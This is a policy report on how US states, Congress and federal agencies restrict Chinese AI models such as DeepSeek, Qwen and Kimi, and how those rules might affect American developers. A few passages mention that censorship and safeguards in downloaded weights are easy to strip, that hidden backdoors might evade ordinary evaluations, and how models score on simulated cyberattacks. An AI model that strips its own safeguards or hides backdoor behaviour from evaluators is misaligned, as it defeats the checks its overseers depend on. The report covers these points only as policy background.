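# US restrictions on Chinese AI models and their effect on American AI developers

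## What Chinese AI models are and how the United States can restrict them

Chinese AI models are general-purpose AI systems that companies in China develop and, in many cases, publish for anyone to download. American businesses use them widely, mostly because they are cheap and good enough. Since January 2025, when a model from the startup DeepSeek alarmed investors and officials, US states, federal agencies and members of Congress have banned Chinese models or tried to. Several states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices within weeks, and later efforts targeted government contracts. By late 2026, federal officials were discussing measures for private business.

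Much of the debate over US measures against Chinese AI is about American companies, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Some people suspect that acting against Chinese AI has become a way to avoid regulating these developers. Others worry that legal tools designed for foreign technology will eventually be applied to them. Judging either claim requires some understanding of what a model is and where it runs.

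### Apps, hosted models and weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and users can reach it only over the internet. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone may download, use and modify the weights. Few developers also publish their training data and code.

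An American can use a Chinese model in three ways: through the developer's app, by connecting their own software to the developer's servers, or by running downloaded weights on a machine in the United States. The model may be the same each time. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, only as a hosted service and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on that day, which allowed American companies to run the model without sending Moonshot any data.

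That matters most for data. People who use a Chinese app or hosted model send their text to the developer, and it may end up in China, where the government or a competitor could access it. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that running the weights locally or with a trusted host removes most of this risk. Airbnb told two House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, and that one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. The committees are determined critics of Chinese AI, but they agreed that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

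A model's built-in behaviour, however, goes wherever its weights are copied, and Chinese content rules shape what developers train into their models. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, found censorship and security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, as set out in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. How much this matters to a business is debatable. Investigators have found the censorship fairly easy to remove, and Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that a model's behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, which is compatible with the absence of a verified case.

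Anyone who runs a model's weights can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) pointed out when it assessed a Chinese model. The same risk applies to American weights.

Dependence on the supplier is the hardest to assess. A hosted provider can raise its prices or withdraw a model. The supplier cannot alter or recall a downloaded copy, but a business that builds on one version will want the next. The committees reported that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and cited reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Switching models also takes work. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

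### The main developers and the capability gap

Four Chinese developers come up again and again:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. Other developers had published more than 100,000 derivative models based on Qwen by March 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).
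- Moonshot AI, a startup with backing from Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi.
- Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, CAISI records.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent estimate of how far Chinese models trail the best American ones. He counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by December 3, 2026, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, so a company that switched from Chinese weights to American ones would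 be using a model about three months further behind. Raschka's method excludes models that laboratories have built but not released, so the true gap may be larger.

Other measurements are less favorable to the open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general capability in early 2026. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

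Cyberattack skills worry governments most. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes two kinds of test of these skills. On short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, it did worse than a second-tier closed model from seven months earlier. Overall, the institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that 6-7 month figure for Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

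The House committees concluded that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They relied on an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as an American model whose maker had thought it too dangerous to release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to Barry's estimate. The estimates of the lag for open-weight models released in 2026 range from about two to eight months, depending on the model and the test.

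A lag of this size puts off few customers because Chinese models are much cheaper. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### From device bans to export controls

American governments can restrict a foreign model in five main ways, listed here roughly from narrow to wide.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | Who can impose it |
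|---|---|---|
| Device ban | Public employees and contractors, on government devices and networks | Governors, state legislatures, agency heads, Congress |
| Procurement ban | Companies that sell to the government | Congress and federal procurement officials; states for their own purchases |
| Disclosure duty | Private companies that use Chinese models | Congress or a state legislature; a federal agency only where it already has the authority |
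| Market-wide ban | Anyone in the country who supplies, hosts or uses the model | Congress; the Commerce Department, under its powers over foreign adversaries' technology |
| Export control | Anyone who sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national at home | Congress; the Commerce Department |

A device ban works well against an app but poorly against model weights, which can run unseen inside another product. In September 2026, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations. The website could use the model without any official installing anything on a phone.

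How much a procurement ban restricts contractors depends on its wording. It may cover only the product the government buys, or also the tools a contractor uses to make that product, or everything the contractor runs. Under the broadest wording, a firm that sells one product to the Pentagon could not use Qwen to answer emails from its other customers.

The newest idea in late 2026 was to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb do so on their websites. The aim was to discourage use of the models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Officials had not decided whether to write a formal rule, and Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

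A market-wide ban would be a much larger step, though existing law provides a way to impose one. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in information technology from foreign adversaries, which under US rules include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Treasury could achieve part of the same effect by sanctioning a developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such sanctions in July 2026 over distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's outputs.

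These restrictions are hard to apply to model weights. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no contracts with Chinese developers and had not paid them, so cutting off payments would have little effect. A ban can forbid people from using weights they have already copied, but it cannot retrieve the copies.

Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they do not stop an American from downloading a Chinese model. The Chinese company Zhipu has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, since January 2025. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the American company Hugging Face, which hosts published models, nevertheless ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware in July 2026 to investigate a break-in. Because export controls restrict the exporter, a control on an AI model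 falls first on the American developer who exports it.

### Rules about origin and rules about capability

All the measures aimed at Chinese models are origin-based, meaning they apply to a model because of who made it or where it was made. A capability-based rule applies to any developer's model because of what the model can do or how much computing went into training it. For example, such a rule could require testing for every model that can complete AISI's simulated network attack.

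The two kinds of rule cover very different models. An origin-based rule covers a weak Chinese model that runs on a phone but not the strongest model built in California. A capability-based rule would usually cover American closed models first, then Chinese open-weight models when they reach the same threshold some months later. That gap is roughly how long the rule would bind only American developers.

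A model's origin can also be hard to establish. The American coding tool Cursor offers Composer 2, a model its makers built on a version of Kimi. DeepSeek has published models it made by further training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Someone has to decide whether each of these models is Chinese, and the people who draft a ban may not have considered the question.

### Substitution and spillover

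Substitution is the claim that restricting Chinese AI reduces or replaces regulation of American developers. This is a causal claim, so it is hard to support by counting laws. If Congress passed ten bans on Chinese models and no safety law for American ones, that would be little evidence of substitution if the same members would have opposed the safety law anyway. Better evidence would be a legislator or official who drops or weakens a domestic rule and cites the China measure as the reason, or a bargain that trades one for the other. Evidence against substitution would include the same people pushing both kinds of rule, or domestic rules advancing while China measures multiply.

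Meinhardt and colleagues note that in 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited DeepSeek's R1 as a reason for a deregulatory approach. He was using Chinese competition as an argument against domestic rules, which is easy to confuse with substitution, where the restrictions themselves must cause the effect.

Spillover is the claim that a definition, power or limit made for foreign AI ends up binding American developers. Spillover and substitution can both be true, even though spillover predicts more constraint on these developers and substitution predicts less. For example, a government might decline to pass a general safety law but still issue occasional security orders against particular companies. Spillover can happen in three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

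The wording of a rule on Chinese models may also cover models made by American developers. A ban on Chinese models "and their derivatives", for example, could cover Composer 2. If an American developer had to change, certify or withdraw its own model because of the wording, that would be evidence of this effect. Exemptions for American-made derivatives, or a narrow reading by agencies and courts, would be evidence against it. A requirement that Airbnb disclose its use of Qwen should not count as evidence either way, because Airbnb uses a Chinese model and the rule is meant to apply to such users.

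Officials may also take a legal power that Congress or a president created to address foreign threats and use it to issue an order against an American developer. The obvious candidates are the government's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and its June 2026 export control on two Anthropic models. The evidence for this kind of reuse is weaker if a court blocks the order, or if the government could have done the same thing under an ordinary domestic power.

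Finally, lawmakers who come to see open weights as dangerous in Chinese hands might copy that idea into domestic policy and restrict American open weights too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that such rules would favour closed systems and leave the lead in open models to other countries. Copying is the hardest of the three to prove. Borrowed language or an explicit appeal to the China measures would be good evidence, but resemblance alone would not, because American policymakers were already debating the risks of open weights before DeepSeek became famous.

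## State bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI

States acted against Chinese AI faster than Congress did. On January 31, 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned the company's software from state devices. His order, announced in *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (Office of the Texas Governor), also covered contractors and personal devices used for work. New York followed on February 10 and Virginia on February 11. Two members of Congress then warned 47 governors that DeepSeek could expose government information to foreign adversaries. By mid-April, twelve states had bans, according to *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (StateTech, 2025).

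By December 2026, at least 15 states had restricted some form of Chinese AI. The table covers 14 of them, and BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* adds Georgia. The count excludes Pennsylvania because only its Treasury banned DeepSeek, and only from its own devices (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *First TikTok, now DeepSeek. Pennsylvania treasurer bans China-based AI chatbot*, 2025). The true total may be higher because StateTech counted only states that had announced a ban, and an agency with a list of forbidden software can add to it without announcing the change.

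| State | Date | Instrument | What is banned | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Jan 31, 2025; widened Jan 26, 2026 | Governor's additions to an existing list | DeepSeek; since 2026 also Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others | State employees and contractors |
| New York | Feb 10, 2025 | Governor's directive under the state's AI-use policy | DeepSeek app | Users of state devices and networks |
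| Virginia | Feb 11, 2025 | Executive order | DeepSeek's applications | State employees and contractors |
| Iowa | Feb 19, 2025 | Governor's directive | DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps | Users of state devices |
| South Dakota | March 2025 | Announcement under a 2023 executive order | DeepSeek, RedNote | Users of state devices; all state contractors |
| Nebraska | Mar 5, 2025 | Executive order | Software from affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party | Users of state devices and networks |
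| Tennessee | Mar 6, 2025 | Additions to an existing list | DeepSeek, Manus | Users of the state network |
| Arkansas | Mar 6, 2025 | Governor's announcement | DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 | Users of state devices |
| North Dakota | By mid-April 2025 | Technical block by the state IT department | DeepSeek | Users of state devices |
| Oklahoma | Mar 21, 2025 | Order of the state's chief information officer | DeepSeek | Users of state devices |
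| Alabama | Mar 26, 2025 | Governor's memo | DeepSeek, Manus and "similar harmful technologies" | State agencies |
| Kansas | Apr 8, 2025 | Statute | DeepSeek's models; any model that one of six countries controls | State agencies |
| Oregon | Signed June 24, 2025; in force Jan 1, 2026 | Statute | Products using AI from listed vendors (DeepSeek is not named) | State agencies, and contractors for their state work |
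| Florida | On the list by Apr 30, 2026 | List under a 2023 statute | DeepSeek, Kimi, Z.ai and other apps | Public employers, including universities |

Most of these bans came from governors or their technology officials, who needed no new law to impose them. The governors of New York, Kansas and Oregon were Democrats, and the others involved were Republicans.

### Lists made for TikTok

States banned DeepSeek quickly because many already had a process for banning apps from government devices. More than half of state governments had earlier banned TikTok from their devices, as Government Technology noted when the first DeepSeek bans appeared. In Texas, Abbott had ordered a list of prohibited technologies in December 2022. The January 2023 version included TikTok, Tencent, Kaspersky and some hardware makers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Security Plan and Model State Agency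 Policy*. To ban DeepSeek, Abbott only had to tell two departments to add it to the list. The same order added three stock-trading apps.

Tennessee acted even faster, banning the AI agent Manus on the day of its launch, according to the State of Tennessee's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025). Officials must have had little time to examine it. New York was unusual in relying on a policy written for AI, the acceptable-use rules it had adopted the year before.

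The Florida Department of Management Services' *Prohibited Applications on Government Devices List* (2024) had 11 entries in October 2024, none of them a chatbot. By April 30, 2026, there were 41, about a dozen of them AI products, according to the University of Florida's *Prohibited Technologies*. One of the original 11 was Tutor.com, an American tutoring service that a Chinese investment firm had bought. It was off the list by 2026, but its inclusion shows that a rule about foreign ownership can cover a business most people would call American.

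Texas made the largest single expansion. In a letter dated January 20, 2026, Abbott (2026) made the new Texas Cyber Command responsible for proposing additions. Six days later he added 26 names, listed in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). They include most of the leading Chinese model developers, but also the battery maker CATL, the clothing retailer Shein and the router brand TP-Link. Abbott said the additions followed a threat assessment, and he justified all of them by the danger that hostile countries would harvest data. Before the update, Texas agencies barred from using DeepSeek could still use Qwen or Kimi, which pose much the same risks.

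### Whether a ban covers the weights

The first bans responded to DeepSeek's phone app, which sends users' text to China. Each state's definition of what it banned determines whether the ban also covers the app's underlying model when it runs on an American server.

Florida bans apps by name, including "Kimi", "MiniMax Agent" and "StepFun: AI Assistant", under a statute that concerns the use of internet applications. On a narrow reading of the statute, a university could still run Kimi's weights on its own hardware, because it would not be installing the Kimi app. Alibaba's Qwen is not on the list, although the company's shopping and payment apps are.

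Texas bans developers as well as apps, so its ban can naturally be read to cover those developers' models too. In *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance*, dated February 5, 2025, McLarty (2025) told the Texas A&M University System that the state had not clarified whether the ban included DeepSeek's open model. He presumed that it did, because the state's list applied to "software, applications, and developers", and told the system's members to keep the model off their machines. The state transport department's *Prohibited Technologies List* (TxDOT, 2026) also names DeepSeek and Alibaba as prohibited developers and extends the ban to their subsidiaries and affiliates.

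The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) bars anyone from using a state agency's device or network to access an "artificial intelligence platform of concern". That term covers "the artificial intelligence model commonly referred to as DeepSeek" and any other model that DeepSeek's company owns or controls. It also covers any model "controlled, directly or indirectly, by a country of concern", meaning China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

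The wording of the Kansas statute probably covers DeepSeek weights on an American server, since the model is the same wherever it runs. Qwen is a harder case because a lawyer for the state would have to argue both that Beijing controls Alibaba and that Alibaba still controls a copy of Qwen that somebody else has downloaded. The second point is difficult to argue because Alibaba cannot alter or recall that copy. The statute may therefore cover few open-weight models besides DeepSeek's, although it looks like a ban on all AI from foreign adversaries.

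Of the state bans, Oregon's has the definition that best fits model weights. The Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to House Bill 3936* (2025) extended an existing ban on certain vendors' products to anything that uses AI, if "the artificial intelligence is developed or owned by a covered vendor". An American company could not sell the state a chatbot built on ByteDance's weights, even if it ran the chatbot in Portland. But the named vendors, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, Kaspersky, Tencent and ZTE, come from older disputes. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not among them, and the ban applies to their models only if the state's chief information officer designates the companies. Alibaba, which owns about a third of Ant Group, might already count as its affiliate.

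Legislators narrowed two of these bills considerably before passing them. Oregon's originally covered AI from any company "incorporated or registered under the laws of a foreign country", according to McSpaden's *HB 3936 Staff Measure Summary*. That would have excluded the French developer Mistral and, on a literal reading, perhaps American companies that register abroad to do business there. An early draft of the Kansas bill prohibited any application that could be used to reach a banned platform. The bill's sponsor removed that phrase because it might have outlawed web browsers, Startland News reported.

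None of this wording settles whether the bans cover derivative models. Texas prohibits Moonshot as a developer, so an official there could plausibly treat Composer 2, which Cursor based on Moonshot's Kimi, as either Moonshot's product or an American one. Federal officials were more explicit in October 2026, when they told agencies to remove both DeepSeek's own products and third-party services built on DeepSeek (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

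### Contractors, universities and local government

South Dakota's ban applies to all government contractors. Oregon's applies to a contractor's system only if the contractor uses it "to a significant extent" in performing a state contract. A software company with one Oregon contract could therefore keep using a banned model for its other customers if it kept the work separate.

Public universities had to work out what the bans meant for students. Bryan (2025) explained in *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* that Virginia's order did not cover students, so James Madison University told its employees to uninstall DeepSeek but did not block it on the campus network. The State University of New York went further than its governor had. Students and staff at its Buffalo campus may not use DeepSeek on university devices or networks, according to Zamer (2026) in *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state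 ban*. Florida requires universities to block the listed apps for everyone on their networks, though students can still use them on personal phones with their own data plans.

Texas's HB 127 also forbids public colleges to sign or renew contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software on a published list. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* includes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. A much narrower statute applies to Texas cities and counties. According to the Texas Department of Information Resources, it covers TikTok and other ByteDance products, so it includes ByteDance's AI services but not DeepSeek.

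### Enforcement and exceptions

States enforce these bans mostly with ordinary IT controls. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Statewide Plan for Preventing Use of Prohibited Technology in State Agencies* tells agencies to track their devices, remove banned apps, block the related web domains and restrict access to app stores. Florida's public employers must be able to wipe an affected device remotely, and employees have 15 days to delete an app after the state adds it to the list of banned apps, according to the law firm Weiss Serota Helfman Cole + Bierman. Kansas requires agencies to delete their accounts but sets no penalty if they don't.

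None of these controls will detect a Chinese model inside an American vendor's product, because the device connects only to the vendor. Where a ban covers model weights, as in Oregon, an agency has to ask the vendor which model a product uses. A vendor that bought that component from another company may not know.

Most exceptions are for police and security work. Kansas allows access for law enforcement and cybersecurity investigations. Oregon's secretary of state and treasurer may permit a banned product for investigatory, regulatory or law enforcement purposes if they first adopt safeguards. In Florida, officers may use a banned app when public safety requires it, and other employees need a waiver. The waiver application must explain how the agency will keep sensitive data safe, according to FindLaw's *Use of applications from foreign countries of concern prohibited*.

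Academic research gets less protection. The Kansas statute has no exception for it. In Texas, the head of an agency can grant a written exception, but only for limited use, and must report it to the state's IT department. A computer scientist at Texas A&M therefore needs permission to study how DeepSeek's weights behave, even on university hardware with no connection to China. This requirement is odd for a policy about data leaving the state, and it could discourage testing that would show whether the models are dangerous.

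### Bills that affect private companies

No state appears to have barred private companies from using Chinese AI in their own business. The nearest attempt, in Florida, concerned only companies that sell to government. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis proposed that state and local agencies stop using "Chinese-created AI tools", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* (2025). The ban in the bill that followed depended on the vendor instead. Under the Florida Senate's *Committee Amendment* (2026), an agency could not knowingly buy AI from a company that was owned or controlled by a foreign country of concern, or organized or based in one. Every AI vendor would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that it was not such a company.

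DeSantis's wording would have covered Qwen inside an American product. Under the bill, the American seller could have truthfully signed the affidavit and still delivered that product, because the test was who owned the seller. The bill would have added paperwork for American companies while leaving many Chinese models in use.

The bill failed anyway. The House version died in a subcommittee on March 13, 2026 (LegiScan, *FL H1395*, 2026). The Senate passed a refiled version 37 to 1 in a special session in April, but the House would not take it up (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Most of the bill dealt with chatbots, children and consumer rights, so its defeat is poor evidence of Florida House members' views on Chinese AI.

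The Kansas act that contains the state's DeepSeek ban also imposed a China-related rule on private institutions, but that rule covers laboratory equipment. Medical and research facilities that receive state money may not use gene sequencers, or the software that runs them, from companies based in a foreign adversary. They had to replace any they already owned and could ask the state to reimburse them. A hospital under this rule can still use DeepSeek on its own computers.

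## Federal bans and the bills on "adversarial AI" in procurement

Federal agencies blocked DeepSeek before Texas did. On January 24, 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, the Navy told personnel not to use the company's AI at work or at home. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, began blocking the service the next week because some employees were already using it. On January 31, NASA barred its staff from using DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices. Several Commerce Department bureaus had imposed similar bans by mid-March.

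These agencies could act quickly because federal law already makes each agency head responsible for the security of the agency's computer systems. But such a block covers only one agency, and its leaders can lift it at any time. Congress had gone further with TikTok in December 2022, when it banned the app from all federal devices by statute.

Congress has enacted two bans aimed at DeepSeek, both in the defense authorization act of December 2025. One covers the Pentagon and its contractors, and the other covers the intelligence agencies. Congress has not enacted a government-wide ban on Chinese AI. For other agencies, the main restriction is the Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 order to remove DeepSeek and services built on it. That order does not cover Alibaba's models, although Reuters had found one on a government website a month earlier. Broader proposals that would cover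 Chinese AI in general are still bills.

### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) on February 7 with 16 co-sponsors from both parties. Gottheimer argued that the Chinese Communist Party would use any available tool to undermine national security, spread disinformation and collect data on Americans. LaHood did not want a company tied to the party to obtain sensitive government or personal data. One concern was that DeepSeek could send users' data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company under US sanctions, according to GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*. Gottheimer and LaHood later warned state governors about DeepSeek.

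The bill would give the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove DeepSeek. The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Any agency that used an exception would have to document how it was reducing the risk.

The bill defines DeepSeek narrowly. It covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High Flyer owns. The same man founded both, and the fund is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder (The Lobby News, 2025). If High Flyer funds DeepSeek but does not own it, the startup might escape the ban by releasing a new app under another name. The bill also probably does not cover DeepSeek's weights when an agency runs them on its own server,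 because it concerns applications and services.

The bill would affect some contractors even though it doesn't mention them. Its definition of "information technology" comes from an older statute and includes equipment that a federal contract requires a contractor to use. The TikTok ban came to cover some contractors' phones in the same way.

Senators Jacky Rosen, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version. Neither chamber has passed the bill. The House version was still in committee in July 2026, according to the tracker PolicySoup.

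### How the No Adversarial AI Act would work

By June 2025, some of the DeepSeek bill's sponsors wanted a rule that was not limited to one company. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) on June 25. The House sponsors were John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, along with LaHood and Ritchie Torres, according to Lokmat Times' *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI*. All four House sponsors had co-sponsored the DeepSeek bill.

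Moolenaar described a new Cold War with AI at its centre and said that government systems should not run on tools built to serve authoritarian interests. Krishnamoorthi wanted a firewall between the government and AI from hostile states. These arguments apply to Qwen and Kimi as much as to DeepSeek, so the sponsors proposed a list that officials could update.

The Federal Acquisition Security Council would compile the list. This is an existing group of officials from several agencies who deal with security risks in the technology the government buys. The bill sets the following timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

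1. Within 60 days, the council lists any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary".
2. Within 90 days, the head of each agency reviews the listed AI and considers whether to exclude or remove it.
3. Within 180 days, OMB publishes the list.
4. After that, the council updates the list at least every 180 days.

Agencies could therefore finish their review three months before the public saw the list. A company that sold an agency a product containing Qwen might first learn about the problem from that agency.

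The bill takes its foreign adversaries from a defense procurement statute that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It then defines a "foreign adversary entity" in four ways:

- the government of one of those countries;
- a foreign person or company that is based there, has its main place of business there or is organized under its laws;
- a company in which such persons together own at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly;
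- anyone subject to the direction or control of any of the above.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are clearly covered because they are headquartered in China. The ownership test can also cover American companies. If three funds based in Shenzhen each held 7 percent of a startup in Texas, their combined 21 percent would make the startup a foreign adversary entity, even if none of the funds had a board seat. The control test has no minimum stake, so it could also apply to a company that had no Chinese shareholders but took instructions from Beijing.

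The bill does not clearly connect these tests to the list. Its definitions apply only to the part that tells agencies what to do. The part that creates the list uses the term "foreign adversary" without defining it. If the term means a country, as it does elsewhere in the bill, the council would be listing AI that China itself had developed, and Alibaba could reasonably argue that Qwen did not belong on the list. The sponsors obviously did not intend this. A court or the council could avoid the problem by reading the bill as a whole, or Congress could fix it with a few words.

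The duty on agencies has a similar gap. The council lists AI by who developed it, but agencies must review AI "provided by" a listed foreign adversary entity. When an agency uses Qwen through an American cloud company, Alibaba developed the model, but the American company arguably provides it. On that reading, the bill would not cover one of the most common ways American organizations use Chinese models.

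#### A duty to consider a ban

The House draft would require agency heads to "review and consider" foreign adversary AI for exclusion and removal, so an official who carefully considered Qwen and decided to keep it would have complied. The draft nevertheless calls its main section a "prohibition" on acquiring and using such AI. *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), from the law firm Akin, likewise said that the bill sought to prohibit federal agencies from using it.

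The bill would also give agencies little new power. It requires them to use section 4713 of title 41, which already lets an agency head exclude a supplier for supply-chain risk. Normally, the agency's heads of purchasing and IT must first jointly recommend the exclusion, and the supplier gets 30 days to respond. The agency head must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

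That last requirement could matter a great deal for open-weight models. If an agency can remove most of the data risk by running a model on its own servers, a supplier could argue that doing so is the less intrusive measure. The agency would then need to explain why self-hosting was not enough, perhaps by pointing to the model's own behavior.

The bill would add a common list and a deadline, so agencies could no longer ignore the issue. This might be enough to change what they do. A determined agency could still keep a listed model, but few officials would want to defend keeping one that the government had publicly listed as foreign adversary AI, particularly if an American model could do the job.

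#### Exceptions and removal from the list

An agency head could approve an exception for scientific research; for evaluation, training, testing or analysis; for counterterrorism or counterintelligence; or to avoid jeopardizing critical functions. The agency would have to notify OMB and one committee in each chamber of Congress in writing. The first two exceptions would allow the kind of testing that CAISI did on DeepSeek. The exception for critical functions is the most open to abuse, because an agency could build a system around a Chinese model and then argue that it could not manage without the model.

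To get a product off the list, its owner would have to certify that a foreign adversary did not produce or develop it, and submit evidence. The council would review the evidence and, if convinced, issue its own certification. It "may" then remove the product. The bill sets no deadline for this decision and contains no provision on appeals.

Evidence that a model is safe would not get it off the list. Qwen would stay listed because Alibaba is Chinese, even if Alibaba published all of Qwen's training data, passed every security test and allowed American inspectors into its offices. Under the bill, only a model's owner can apply for its removal, so an American company that hosts Qwen could not. The list is therefore based purely on origin, although an agency could still consider a model's safety when deciding whether to exclude it.

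Krishnamoorthi tried to attach the proposal to the House defense bill in the summer of 2025 through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. Congress eventually passed a different, narrower ban. According to PolicySoup, the Senate version of the original bill was still in committee in June 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert listed the House version as under deliberation in April. These bills and the DeepSeek bill will expire if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027, when its current two-year term ends.

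### The defense act for fiscal 2026

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so members with an AI proposal often try to attach it to the bill. Most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed this way, according to Lawfare. Provisions in a defense act tend to concern the agencies the act covers, which helps explain why the statutory bans on Chinese AI apply to defense and intelligence but not, for example, to the Department of Education.

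President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act on December 18, 2025. Section 1532 contains the Pentagon ban and treats DeepSeek much more harshly than other Chinese developers. Its text is available in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

The ban is mandatory for DeepSeek. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, including successors, and AI from any entity that High Flyer funds, supports, owns or has a stake of at least 20 percent in. This definition closed the ownership gap in the DeepSeek bill. Because the ban depends on who developed the AI, it also applies to DeepSeek's weights on a Pentagon server with no connection to China.

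For other Chinese developers, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to remove their AI, and only where he determined that it posed a risk to national security. The act calls these developers "covered artificial intelligence companies". A company that produces or provides AI models or applications falls into this group if it meets any of three tests:

- It appears on the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several export-control and sanctions lists, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
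- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is subject to "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence by one of those countries, as the Secretary determines under the rules for companies that handle classified work.

Zhipu meets the first two tests because it is a Chinese company on the Entity List, which is part of the Consolidated Screening List. But being a covered company does not by itself lead to a ban. If the Secretary considers guidance on Zhipu and decides against issuing it, the Pentagon can keep using GLM.

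Several summaries miss this distinction. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) told clients that the section prohibits both the Pentagon and contractors from using AI from the four countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* gave a similar account. The act's wording does not support this reading. Still, a contractor whose lawyers have said that all Chinese AI is illegal will probably avoid all of it, so the mistake could make the ban broader in practice than the one Congress enacted.

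#### What contractors may not do

Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. Suppose a software company writes logistics software for the Army and a booking system for a hotel chain. Its programmers may not use a DeepSeek coding assistant on the Army's software, even if the finished product contains nothing from DeepSeek, but they may use it on the booking system. They may use Qwen on both unless the Secretary issues guidance against it, in which case the ban automatically extends to contractors.

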